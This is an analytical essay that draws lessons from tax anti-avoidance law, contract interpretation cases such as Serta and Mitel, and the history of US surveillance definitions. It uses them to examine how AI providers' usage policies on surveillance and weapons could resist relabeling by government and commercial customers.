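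Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. It applies when an avoidance transaction produces a tax benefit and the result abuses the provisions involved. A reform passed in June 2024 made the rule stricter. A transaction used to be exempt if its primary purpose was something other than tax, but it now counts as an avoidance transaction if tax was one of its main purposes. A significant lack of economic substance is now an important sign of abuse. The reform also added a penalty of 25 percent of the tax benefit, which taxpayers can avoid by disclosing the transaction, and a preamble stating that the rule can apply whether or not Parliament foresaw the scheme.

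Penalties matter because a scheme that will probably fail can still be worth buying. Suppose a scheme saves tax T for a fee F, and the penalty rate is r. Ignoring interest and legal costs, the buyer gains on average if the chance that the authority finds and defeats the scheme is below (T − F) / (T × (1 + r)). For the farmer, T is £200,000 and F is £30,000.

| Rule | Penalty on the farmer | The scheme pays if the chance of defeat is below |
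|---|---|---|
| *Ramsay*, no penalty | none | 85% |
| US, disclosed | £40,000 | 71% |
| Canada, undisclosed | £50,000 | 68% |
| US, undisclosed | £80,000 | 61% |
| UK, maximum | £120,000 | 53% |

If HMRC examined only half of such returns, the farmer would gain £10,000 on average even if the scheme always failed when examined. A general rule with a heavy penalty therefore deters little unless the authority can also find the schemes.

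### Whether the rules work

In April 2019 a minister told Parliament that every case referred to Britain's GAAR advisory panel had ended in HMRC's favor. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions. The first concerned staff paid in gold bullion. In another, described in Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017), £500,000 passed through trusts to cancel a £460,000 loan that a director owed to his own company. By 2021 HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices based on the opinions, nearly 200 for each one, because it can use an opinion on a marketed scheme against everyone who bought an equivalent scheme.

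However, HMRC chooses which cases to refer and appoints the panel's members. At least 80 percent of the published opinions concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors, many of them nearly identical. The record shows that the rule catches flagrant schemes and that informed people agree about those. It offers little evidence about difficult cases and none about how many schemes the rule deterred.

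Canada has a better sample of difficult cases. By the end of 2023, its Supreme Court had decided six cases under the general rule, and the government had won four. In the latest, *Deans Knight* (2023), a company had about C$90 million of unused deductions, which would have been restricted if an investor had acquired control through a majority of the votes. The company instead gave the investor much of the practical power by contract and kept the investor's votes below a majority, much like the arrangement with the orphan subsidiary in McBarnet's example from company accounts. The court denied the deductions. Six appeals is a small sample, though, and parties take mainly uncertain cases that far.

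Few studies measure how a general rule affects taxpayers' behavior. *The Effect of the General Anti-Avoidance Rule on Corporate Tax Avoidance in China* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) found that listed companies avoided less tax after China adopted a general rule in 2008. The law that introduced the rule also cut the corporate tax rate from 33 to 25 percent and brought in new rules on loans and prices within company groups. Lower rates make avoidance less profitable, so comparing the years before and after cannot easily separate the general rule's effect from the effects of the other changes.

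Official estimates of lost tax have the same limitation. HMRC attributes about £0.5 billion a year to avoidance schemes marketed to individuals, less than it used to. That is under 1 percent of the British tax gap, the difference between the tax HMRC expects and the tax it receives, which was £59.2 billion in 2024–25. But the decline may not be due to the general anti-avoidance rule, because Parliament introduced other measures against avoidance during the same period, including demands for disputed tax before a case is over. The estimates are also uncertain. ICAEW's *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) notes that HMRC revised its estimate of the 2023–24 gap from 5.3 to 6 percent of all tax due within a year. HMRC calls its breakdown by type of behavior "illustrative", and the avoidance figure depends on HMRC's own view of what Parliament intended.

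Disclosure rules are meant to help tax authorities find avoidance schemes. Since 2004, British promoters have had to report certain schemes to HMRC, which gives each a number for clients to put on their tax returns. Tax Research UK's *HMRC's failure* (2012) cited National Audit Office figures showing that the number of marketed schemes in use was still rising eight years later. The author was a critic of HMRC, and the count would also rise if promoters became better at reporting, so we can't tell from it what would have happened without the duty to report.

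Tax advisers can also try to avoid the test that triggers disclosure. The British rules cover an arrangement only if a tax advantage is a main benefit, and Freedman warned in 2004 that this might help those at the edge of the industry to escape while cautious advisers reported everything. In August 2026 a tribunal ruled that the firm Property118 had not needed to disclose two schemes for landlords, because their main purpose was not a tax advantage. Tax Policy Associates' *Property118's tribunal win* (2026) considers the ruling vulnerable on appeal and points out that the tribunal did not decide whether the schemes reduce anyone's tax. The firm nevertheless began using the ruling to sell the schemes again.

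Large American companies responded similarly to a rule that, from 2010, required them to list their uncertain tax positions for the authorities, mainly those for which they had set money aside in their accounts. Towery's *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting for Income Taxes* (2017) found that companies then set aside less money but did not claim fewer tax benefits. The accounting reserve triggered the disclosure and was apparently easier to change than the tax planning. A usage policy that required customers to report "surveillance projects" would give them a similar reason to call the projects something else.

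### The objection that nobody can know the law

Critics of general rules say that people should be able to know the law before they act. Every rule has some doubtful cases, but Prebble and Prebble concede that a general anti-avoidance rule arguably has nothing else, since lawmakers need it precisely for schemes they cannot foresee. They compare it with a 1935 decree in the Free City of Danzig that made it a crime to offend "sound popular feeling". One reason for concern comes from Friedrich Hayek's account of liberty, in which people who cannot tell when a rule applies have not chosen to put themselves under it.

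Broad anti-avoidance rules also give officials discretion. In 1936 and 1938 Parliament passed very wide provisions against people who moved assets into foreign trusts but could still enjoy the income. Picciotto quotes a leading tax barrister's complaint that the provisions were tolerable only if officials used their discretion about whom to tax, and that this amounted to a "suspension of the rule of law". The dissent in *Liberty Global* similarly objected to giving courts and the government so much room to decide what Congress had intended. Davis Polk tells clients that the tax authority now has "practical carte blanche" to invoke the doctrine in the Tenth Circuit.

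Freedman replies that certainty is the wrong test for this kind of rule. Certainty matters a great deal at the border between evasion and avoidance, because people can go to prison for evasion. At the border between avoidance that succeeds and avoidance that fails, the usual consequence is that somebody pays more tax, and precision mostly helps people who want to stand just outside the line. The detailed rules do not provide certainty anyway, as the disagreement among experienced judges over the Barclays pipeline shows. Freedman would therefore accept some uncertainty, provided that the compliant majority can find out how the tax authority will treat them and that officials do not decide arbitrarily. Freedman also argues that the principle should come from Parliament, because judges who invent one invite the objection that they are making tax law. Lord Hoffmann had said in 2001 that the courts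 had no constitutional authority to impose such a principle.

Freedman was defending a rule that did not yet carry a penalty, and a 60 percent penalty makes uncertainty more costly. The double reasonableness test answers this in part by giving the taxpayer the benefit of any fair disagreement, but the rule therefore misses schemes that are merely doubtful. Prebble and Prebble offer some evidence that general rules do not frighten people out of legitimate business. One of them has often asked meetings of tax professionals for an example of a sound transaction that somebody abandoned because of such a rule, and nobody has produced one. This evidence is informal, and clients may never tell their advisers about plans they dropped early, but it does shift the burden of proof to those who say the harm is common.

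Picciotto argues that the meaning of detailed rules is also unsettled, because people read them partly according to what they think the rules ought to require. His example is the Vestey family, British meat traders who fought the tax authority over foreign trusts for decades. They thought Britain had no good claim to tax profits made abroad while their American competitors paid almost nothing, and the courts repeatedly agreed with their reading of the law. He therefore recommends stating a principle that explains why the rule is fair, supported by detailed rules that serve as non-exhaustive examples. A provider that bans "surveillance" without giving a reason will probably meet the same resistance from an intelligence agency that considers its work lawful and necessary.

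Advance clearance reduces uncertainty without making the rule precise. A taxpayer describes a planned transaction, and the tax authority says whether it will object. In 1997, a committee of tax experts proposed a British general rule with a clearance procedure, but the revenue authority was skeptical about clearances in its 1998 version, and the proposal failed. The British rule of 2013 has no clearance procedure. In the United States, the tax authority has said it will not rule in advance on whether a transaction has economic substance.

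People may not seek advance clearance even where it is available. Givati's *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009) found that American taxpayers seldom ask for advance rulings and argued that they hold back strategically, because a request draws attention to a transaction the tax authority might never have noticed. OpenAI requires national security customers to get approval before they start, so customers who admit they are in that category cannot choose to skip the request.

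### What a tax authority has that an AI company lacks

HMRC can compel taxpayers, and often third parties such as banks, to hand over documents. The threat of an audit also changes behavior. Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman (2012), in *Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?*, estimated that raising the chance of an audit from 19 to 37 percent raised the share of profits that American companies paid in tax by nearly two percentage points. An AI company that runs its own model can see every request sent to it, which is more than any tax authority sees of a taxpayer's daily business. But the company cannot compel the broker in case A to reveal what the broker sold, or inspect the agency's files to see what happened to the answers. Anthropic's standard terms let it ask the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information.

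The remedies also differ. A provider can cut off a customer much faster than HMRC can take a scheme to its panel, but it has no statutory penalties, and a customer who loses access on discovery has already benefited from everything done until then. In the farmer's case, the authority can calculate the proper bill years later and collect it with interest, which largely repairs the damage, but a provider that decides after six months that a ranking tool was a targeting system cannot undo the attacks made with it.

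Tax authorities also have a statute that tells courts to look past the form of a transaction, and British courts must take HMRC's approved guidance into account. Even so, judges have sometimes declined to apply such statutes. Australia had a broad general rule, but the tax commissioner seldom won with it while Sir Garfield Barwick was chief justice, from 1964 to 1981. In *Cridland* (1977), the High Court let a university student average his income over several years as though he were a farmer, because he had bought a share in a farming trust that entitled him to one dollar a year. Australia's Parliament wrote a more detailed rule in 1981. A usage policy is in a weaker position than a statute because one company wrote it, and an arbitrator's authority to apply it comes from the contract.

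Unlike an AI company, a tax authority does not need the business of those it enforces rules against. Most people and companies cannot choose another tax authority, so HMRC does not lose its income when it angers one of them. Large taxpayers can still put pressure on governments by leaving. The Vesteys moved to Argentina in 1915 and offered to return if Britain taxed them no more heavily than their American rivals. An AI company that enforces a clause against a large customer loses that customer's fees, and a competitor with looser terms may win the contract. Governments are the customers with the most to gain from a narrow reading of a weapons or surveillance clause, and they can also retaliate, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

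## Reading a clause by its purpose

Tax judges can look past the form of a scheme because a statute, or in Britain the cases that followed *Ramsay*, allows it. No such statute covers AI usage policies. When a customer follows the words of a policy but defeats its purpose, the provider has to persuade a judge or an arbitrator to read a private contract by its purpose. Courts often do this, but usually to choose between meanings the words allow. They are much less willing to extend a ban to something its words leave out.

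### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers still discuss an example from H. L. A. Hart's 1958 paper "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals", a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge can simply apply the words in the core, but has to decide cases in the penumbra on other grounds, such as the rule's social aim.

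Lon Fuller of Harvard replied that judges need to know a rule's purpose even to apply its core. Suppose local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. It is certainly a vehicle, but Fuller doubted that anyone could tell whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. His other example was a rule against sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has broken the rule as worded, though it was presumably meant to stop the man with the blanket and not the passenger.

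Reading the rule by its purpose means excusing the passenger, whom the words cover, and fining the man with the blanket, whom they miss. Excusing the passenger is much like excusing the mountain rescue team that breaks a ban on location tracking. The man with the blanket, however, can fairly complain that he had no warning. A provider that wants purpose to defeat relabeling has to apply a restriction to conduct its words miss, which is harder to justify than making an exception.

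Frederick Schauer defended Hart in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), arguing that the truck shows plain words can give a clear answer that is bad. He also argued that rules are useful partly because people can follow them without reopening the reasons behind them. Hart later accepted that the obvious purpose of a rule can help settle what its words mean. Fuller's method also works less well when people disagree about the purpose. A ban on vehicles might be meant to prevent accidents, noise or exhaust fumes, and a silent electric scooter can cause accidents but not the other two. An intelligence agency and an AI company could disagree in the same way about why a policy bans surveillance.

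### Contracts under English law

English courts ask what a contract would mean to a reasonable person who knew the background the parties knew. Lord Hoffmann set out this approach in *Investors Compensation Scheme v West Bromwich Building Society* (1997). Investors who had received bad financial advice signed over their legal claims to a compensation scheme, but the form let them keep "any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" against the building society that had lent them money. Read literally, this left the scheme with no claims against the society. The House of Lords held, by four to one, that the investors had kept only claims to rescind, or cancel, their mortgages. Hoffmann reasoned that the background can show that the parties used the wrong words.

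The Supreme Court was more cautious in *Arnold v Britton* (2015). Some tenants of holiday chalets had agreed to pay a service charge of £90 a year, rising by 10 percent every year. For a lease granted in 1980, the charge was over £2,500 by 2015 and would exceed £550,000 by 2072. The clause described the payment as a proportionate part of the landlord's costs, so the tenants argued that the figure was only an upper limit. The court rejected this argument by four to one. Lord Neuberger held that a court should not use commercial common sense to override clear words, or to rescue people from a bargain that turned out badly.

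*Wood v Capita* (2017) is closer to the problem of a restriction that omits one route to a result. Capita had bought an insurance broker, and the seller had agreed to cover losses from mis-selling that followed from claims or complaints registered with a regulator. The broker's own staff then raised concerns about mis-selling, and the company told the regulator. Capita had to compensate customers, though none had complained. The Supreme Court held that the seller did not have to pay. Lord Hodge explained that judges use both text and context, and that the balance depends on the contract, with the text given more weight when skilled lawyers drafted it.

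English courts give labels less weight. In *Street v Mountford* (1985), a landlord had let two rooms under a "licence" because tenants had statutory protection from high rents and eviction and licensees did not. The House of Lords held that the occupier was a tenant, whatever the document called her, because she had exclusive possession of the rooms for a term at a rent. But the decision depended on a legal category that the parties could not change. Similarly, in *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the Supreme Court treated the drivers' status as a question about statutes that protect workers, so it did not start from the written contracts. An AI provider has no such statute to rely on, so the meaning of "surveillance" in its policy depends on the contract itself.

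### Contracts under American law

The American text that most supports reading a clause by its purpose is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but need not. Section 202 gives "great weight" to the parties' main purpose if a court can identify it. Section 205 requires both sides to act in good faith and deal fairly when carrying out and enforcing any contract. A comment on that section lists types of bad faith that courts have recognized, the first of which is "evasion of the spirit of the bargain". Under the same comment, subterfuge breaches the duty even if the person responsible believes it is justified. English law has no such general duty, though judges have found one in some long-term contracts.

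How much these sections help depends on the state. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968), a contractor had agreed to cover damage to property arising from its work on a steam turbine, and it then damaged the turbine. California's highest court held that the trial judge should have considered evidence that the parties meant only other people's property, because the words could reasonably mean that. New York courts are stricter. If a written agreement is complete and clear, they enforce its plain meaning and do not consider outside evidence of what the parties intended. In the leading case, *Greenfield v. Philles Records* (2002), a singing group, the Ronettes, had transferred ownership of their recordings in a 1963 contract. The court held that the unconditional transfer allowed use in films and television, even though the contract did not mention those uses.

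### What a purpose clause can add

A purpose clause usually appears in a preamble or in the recitals, the introductory statements that explain why the parties are making the contract. Under the traditional English rule from *Ex parte Dawes* (1886), clear recitals can settle the meaning of an ambiguous promise, but a clear promise overrides recitals that conflict with it. A New York appeals court took a similar view in *Grand Manor v. Hamilton Equities* (2009), holding that a recital may help interpret an ambiguous term but cannot create rights beyond the operative terms.

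Help with ambiguity is still valuable, because courts may otherwise read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, a rule that section 206 of the *Restatement* generally supports. The rule is partly about fairness, since the drafter could have been clear and may have left the term vague on purpose. It suits usage policies well, because the provider writes them and most customers cannot change them. It is weaker in negotiated contracts, and companies often include a term stating that neither side counts as the drafter. Courts also tend to apply the rule late, and in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019) the US Supreme Court described it as a last resort for when ordinary methods fail to show what the parties intended.

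Case B shows why that order matters. The drone maker's provider bans "weapons targeting", and the maker argues that targeting means steering a weapon, not ranking possible targets for a human operator. If both readings are reasonable and nothing else decides between them, the provider probably loses because it drafted the ban. A stated purpose of keeping the model out of decisions about whom to attack would support the provider's broader reading, and a court would consider that purpose before reading the ban against the drafter. Anthropic's stated aim of preventing uses that contribute to "real-world harm" would help much less, because the drone maker could argue that better ranking protects bystanders.

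A stated purpose can also help the customer. If a clause says the tracking ban protects people from stalking and repression, a rescue team looking for a lost hiker could argue that the ban doesn't cover its search. A security firm compiling files on protest organizers would make the same argument with less justification. A provider that states its purpose therefore has to accept that people may use it to argue for a narrower ban.

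### Two debt swaps

On December 31, 2024, two appeals courts applied New York law to similar "uptier" deals and reached opposite results. In an uptier, a struggling borrower and a majority of its lenders exchange the majority's loans for new ones that rank ahead of everyone else's. The remaining lenders keep the old loans and may recover little if the company fails.

Loan agreements usually limit favoritism by requiring lenders of the same class to share repayments in proportion to what they are owed. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Serta Simmons Bedding, L.L.C.* (2024) illustrates this with a borrower that owes five lenders $30 million each. To repay $30 million in total, the borrower must pay each lender $6 million instead of paying off one of them.

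Serta, a mattress maker, had a 2016 loan agreement with a sharing rule of this kind, which could be changed only with the consent of every affected lender. The agreement exempted two kinds of loan buyback from the rule: Dutch auctions open to all lenders, which it described in detail, and "open market purchases", which it did not define. In June 2020 Serta and a bare majority of its main lenders exchanged about $1.2 billion of old loans for about $875 million of new ones that ranked higher, and the majority lent another $200 million. They named the contract an "Open Market Purchase and Cashless Exchange Agreement" and wrote in its recitals that the sharing rule would not apply to payments for the old loans.

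At first, a Texas bankruptcy judge found the term "open market purchase" clear and held that the deal fell within it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It cited dictionaries that define an open market as one in which any buyer or seller may trade, and concluded that Serta should have bought on the secondary market, where investors trade existing loans. The majority lenders argued that the term included privately negotiated deals wherever there was competition. The court objected that this reading ignored the word "market" and made the Dutch auction exception pointless, because Serta could always have negotiated privately instead.

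The relabeling failed in *Serta*, but the judges relied mainly on the words of the exception. They called equal treatment a "sacred right" but did not use it to stretch the text. Some evidence supported the opposite reading. A respected industry guide described open market purchases as deals that a borrower could negotiate one-on-one with individual lenders. The court gave the guide limited weight, partly because the guide was discussing buybacks up to an agreed amount. Some of the excluded lenders had also proposed a similar debt swap. Two courts had now given the same term opposite meanings, so the drafters had taken a large risk by leaving it undefined.

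When the case returned to Texas, the majority lenders tried a second definition, arguing that a debt swap was not a "payment" and so the sharing rule had never applied. The rule covered payments that a lender obtained voluntarily or involuntarily, by set-off "or otherwise". The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *In re Serta Simmons Bedding, LLC* (2026), held that "or otherwise" covered the swap. Set-off, in which two debts cancel each other, involves no cash either, so the swap resembled something already on the list. The airplane in *McBoyle*, by contrast, did not resemble the cars and trucks in that statute.

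The excluded lenders could recover a large sum because the agreement required any lender that received more than its share to buy into the other lenders' loans at face value. The majority had received $734 million of the new debt for their first-lien loans, which had the first claim on Serta's assets. *The Cost of an Improper Uptier* (Carty, Plowman and Waters, 2026) sets out the calculation. The excluded lenders' share would have been $348 million, and they would also have kept old loans worth about $137 million. Instead they had old loans worth about $224 million, so the court awarded them the $261 million difference, plus interest at 9 percent a year. Settlements and other adjustments later reduced the total to $161.5 million. An AI provider would find it hard to prove any loss from a breach of its surveillance ban, because the people harmed are not parties to the contract.

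Later rulings in *Serta* have not changed the reading of "open market purchase". The Fifth Circuit revised its opinion twice in early 2025 but kept that reading, and the Texas court followed it in 2026. Funds managed by Invesco, one of the majority lenders, have since reached a confidential settlement. According to Law360's *Invesco Funds Settle In Serta Uptier Ch. 11 Appeal*, the settlement ends appeals of the Texas ruling on damages.

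The other borrower was Mitel, a communications company that made its deal in October 2022. Its agreement let it "purchase" loans from its lenders "at any time", with no mention of an open market. The excluded lenders argued that Mitel had refinanced or exchanged the loans instead of purchasing them. In *Ocean Trails CLO VII v MLN Topco Ltd* (2024), five judges of the New York Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously rejected the argument. They held that a deal can be both an exchange and a purchase, and that nothing in the agreement required payment in cash. The wording of the exception probably explains most of the difference between the two results, since Serta could also have called its swap a "purchase" in the ordinary sense.

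The excluded lenders also argued that the deal had effectively amended terms that Mitel could not change without their consent. The court replied that the parties could have covered an "effective or functional amendment", as they had elsewhere in the agreement, but had used words suggesting a change to the actual text. Similarly, if one clause of a usage policy covers indirect ways of reaching a result and the next does not, a court may conclude that the provider left the indirect ways open on purpose.

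Good faith did not help the lenders in *Mitel* either. The court reasoned that sophisticated parties had written detailed rules about when lenders would and would not share equally, so no reasonable person would assume an extra promise. *$400M Serta Ruling Offers Warning On Uptier Deal Risks* (Aycock, 2026) cites another New York ruling, *Musicland* (2008), that good faith cannot create duties inconsistent with a contract's express terms. The article also describes *KeyBank v. Franklin Advisers* (2020), in which lenders claimed that a $100 million refinancing was a "subterfuge" to move one group ahead of another. There, a bankruptcy court refused to dismiss the claim, though it did not find a breach. A provider with a long, detailed policy may therefore find good faith less useful than a provider with a short one, because the detail suggests that the parties settled the limits themselves.

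*Mitel* will probably remain the more influential decision on this wording in New York. The state's highest court will not review the ruling because the company's reorganization plan dismissed the New York claims in 2025 (Davis Polk, *Mitel emerges from chapter 11*). First Department decisions bind courts in New York City (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), while the Fifth Circuit's reading does not bind New York courts (Simpson Thacher, 2025).

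### How people judge letter and spirit

Experiments suggest that ordinary people also put text first. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) gave participants rules and asked whether various acts broke them. Some acts violated both the words and the purpose of a rule, some violated neither, and some violated only one, as with Fuller's sleeping passenger and the man with the blanket. Both text and purpose influenced the answers, but text had the stronger effect. Purpose mattered more when conditions encouraged quick judgment, and text mattered more when they encouraged analysis. If the same is true of arbitrators, a party that relies on the spirit of a clause is more likely to lose when the arbitrators write a careful decision.

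*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022) covers a larger set of studies, with 5,794 participants in total and a survey experiment in 15 countries. Participants again tended to follow the letter of a rule, though how strongly they did so varied a good deal between countries. Legal experts relied on the text more than laypeople did, because their moral view of an act had less influence on whether they thought it broke the rule. In another experiment, pairs of players had to give matching answers without communicating. Rewarding a match made them stick more closely to the literal meaning, presumably because each could guess that the other would do the same.

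This result is relevant to contracts between companies and governments. Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, disagree about which military uses are acceptable, so neither can assume that an outsider shares its view of a clause's purpose, but both have the same text. However, the participants judged simple rules from short descriptions, without the lawyers, witnesses and contract history that an arbitrator would have. Experts who prefer to follow the text can also disagree about what it means, as the two readings of "open market purchase" show.

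In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Kevin Tobia tested ways of finding a word's plain meaning by asking laypeople, law students and judges whether various things belonged to everyday categories such as "vehicle". Those who used a dictionary definition tended to include more things than people relying on their ordinary understanding, and those who used examples of how people write the word tended to include fewer. A customer and a provider could therefore both consult respectable sources and still disagree about what counts as "surveillance" or a "weapon", a dispute that a definition in the contract avoids.

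*Loopholes* (Bridgers et al., 2025) reports three psychological studies of deliberate misunderstanding, in which someone does what a request literally asks and ignores what the speaker wanted. People exploited loopholes most often when dealing with equals or with someone who had power over them. Participants reliably distinguished this behavior from compliance and open refusal. They also expected it most when the two people's goals conflicted and refusing would have bad consequences.

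In *Learning Loopholes* (2025), Bridgers and colleagues ran four studies with 723 participants and found that children start exploiting loopholes at about age five or six. Children aged four to ten expected to get into less trouble for using a loophole than for disobeying. McBarnet observed the same advantage among companies, which can lose a case over a clever scheme without the stigma of fraud.

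These findings suggest which customers are likely to relabel. Participants expected people to use loopholes when they had conflicting goals and a lot to lose by refusing, and a small contractor that depends on a provider's model is in that position. A customer as powerful as the Pentagon can instead demand that the provider remove the restriction. The studies concerned everyday relationships and most participants were American, so the findings are only suggestive about institutions, where lawyers may look for loopholes routinely.

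### A bare purpose clause in an AI contract

Suppose a usage policy bans "intercepting private communications" and opens by stating that it aims to prevent the surveillance of individuals. The agency in case A, which buys location records and asks a model thousands of small questions about them, has not intercepted anything. A New York court would probably enforce the ban as written and treat the opening statement as irrelevant. An English court would probably reach the same result, because the provider's narrow wording does not look like a mistake. A California court might hear evidence about what the parties meant, but "intercepting" can hardly mean buying records from a broker. The provider could argue that the agency evaded the spirit of the bargain, but a court would probably reply that the ban never covered purchased data.

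The same purpose clause would be much more useful if the policy banned "surveillance" without defining it. The agency could argue that the word means live monitoring, and the provider could argue that it includes reconstructing somebody's movements from records. Both readings are possible, but the stated aim supports the provider's. A court could also consider the whole pattern of use, including the software that files each answer under a person's name. The provider would probably win if it could prove that pattern.

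Under Anthropic's standard terms, an arbitrator would decide the dispute instead of a judge. Arbitrators can give purpose more weight than a New York judge would, and American courts rarely correct them. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the US Supreme Court let an arbitrator's reading of a contract stand without deciding whether it was right, because the arbitrator had at least been interpreting the contract. This freedom makes the result harder for both sides to predict, and courts are just as unlikely to correct an arbitrator who reads the ban too narrowly.

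A purpose clause probably helps a provider most before a dispute reaches an arbitrator. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes violated the policy, and showing that the belief was reasonable is easier than proving a breach. If the customer's conduct falls under the clause's stated purpose, that supports the belief even when the wording is debatable.

Moving the purpose from the preamble into the customer's promises would change the analysis more than describing the provider's aims better. If the customer agrees not to use the model to reconstruct a person's movements "by any means", the court no longer has to infer a restriction from the purpose. New York courts' insistence on the text then helps the provider, because they enforce broad words as written, just as they do narrow ones. In *Serta*, for example, the words "or otherwise" covered the majority lenders' debt swap.

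## Defining surveillance so that a new name does not change the answer

A promise not to surveil people "by any means" covers every method of surveillance, but the customer can still argue that what it is doing isn't surveillance. American intelligence agencies are well prepared to make that argument, because for decades they have given ordinary words technical meanings, often in secret. If a contract with such an agency uses one of these words without defining it, the agency can claim that its own meaning applies.

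### How official meanings moved

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order the release of records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Most readers would take that to mean records with some connection to a suspect. Starting in 2006, the court approved orders for all of a phone company's daily call records, reasoning that the whole database was relevant because investigators needed it to find the few records that mattered. In 2012, the National Security Agency (NSA) searched the database for fewer than 300 phone numbers. The program became public in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court held that "relevant" did not cover such bulk collection.

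Congress then required each request to start from a "specific selection term", such as a phone number, and ruled out terms as broad as an area code. This limited where a search could start, but the NSA could also get the call records of everyone the target had been in contact with. If each person calls 100 others, one target leads to 10,000 people. In 2018, orders covering 11 targets produced about 434 million call records, including duplicates.

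Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Agencies may not "intentionally target" anyone known to be in the United States, or target a foreigner in order to reach a particular person there. But the communications they collect include foreigners' messages to and from Americans, and agencies call this "incidental collection." As The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* points out, "incidental" here means secondary, not accidental.

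In 2011 the court also let the NSA search the stored messages using Americans' phone numbers and email addresses, because the ban on targeting applied only when the messages were first collected. The FBI ran up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' information in 2021, about 1.9 million of them in a single investigation of foreign hackers. A federal privacy board concluded in 2014 that the program's core was lawful and valuable, but the searches for Americans troubled the board. A federal judge in Brooklyn has since held that such searches ordinarily need a warrant. Masnick and Cushing (2026) report on Techdirt that the statute lapsed in June 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that officials can still compel companies to help until March 2027 under a renewal from March 2026.

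The Defense Department's 1982 intelligence regulation treated information as "collected" only once an employee had received it for use. Electronic data also had to be "processed into intelligible form", so stored messages that had not been processed did not count. The department's 2016 manual dropped that condition and counts information as collected on receipt. In March 2013, before that change, a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, then added "Not wittingly". After the NSA's phone program became public, Clapper compared collecting data to taking a book off the shelf and reading it, but later told the Senate committee that the answer had been "clearly erroneous".

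The old regulation treated storage as the harmless part of the operation. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) explains that the government's defense of section 702 treats searching as the harmless part instead, because it counts only the initial targeting and collection as surveillance. An agency that can choose between these positions can describe either storage or searching as something other than surveillance.

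An agency that buys data avoids both questions. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the decision as covering location data it bought. Laperruque notes that no independent court has ruled on the legality of such purchases. He cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of them were Americans, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans. The agencies can reply that anyone may buy this data, including foreign governments, and that a rule that stopped only the US military from buying it would protect nobody's privacy.

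Language models make these data purchases matter more. One person quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) said that surveillance used to be limited by collection and is now limited by the capacity for analysis. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* explains that it was previously impractical to read every message in a large database, but a model could read them all and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, also warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models against Americans. In a comment published in Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026), the researcher Wolfie Christl adds that the models' errors and biases would make the harm worse.

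### OpenAI's two clauses

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) contains two versions of OpenAI's surveillance terms with the Pentagon, published within three days. The contract allows "all lawful purposes". The February 28 version required intelligence work with private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other authorities, and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities".

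After heavy criticism, the company announced two more sentences on March 2. The first requires the military, "consistent with applicable laws" that the clause lists, not to let the system be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The second begins "For the avoidance of doubt" and states that the Department "understands this limitation to prohibit" any "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

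The public has not seen the rest of the contract, which may change what these words mean. In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a version that the Pentagon had released in a lawsuit, but both OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that it was final.

The digital rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. Almost any program has some constraint. The NSA's phone program limited who could search its database, among other constraints, so even it could pass as constrained. OpenAI's spokesperson Kate Waters replied that, in practical terms, the clause stops the military from analyzing Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". That would be a much stronger restriction, but the published clause does not include those words.

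The phrase "private information" had a similar weakness. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs". The March version fixed this by naming commercially acquired information, a point that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wanted to make especially clear. OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, had told a questioner that the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to acquire or analyze commercial data at scale. The Intercept called this false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the Pentagon as a buyer of such data. If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's belief, they may have thought that a ban on unlawful use already covered the main danger.

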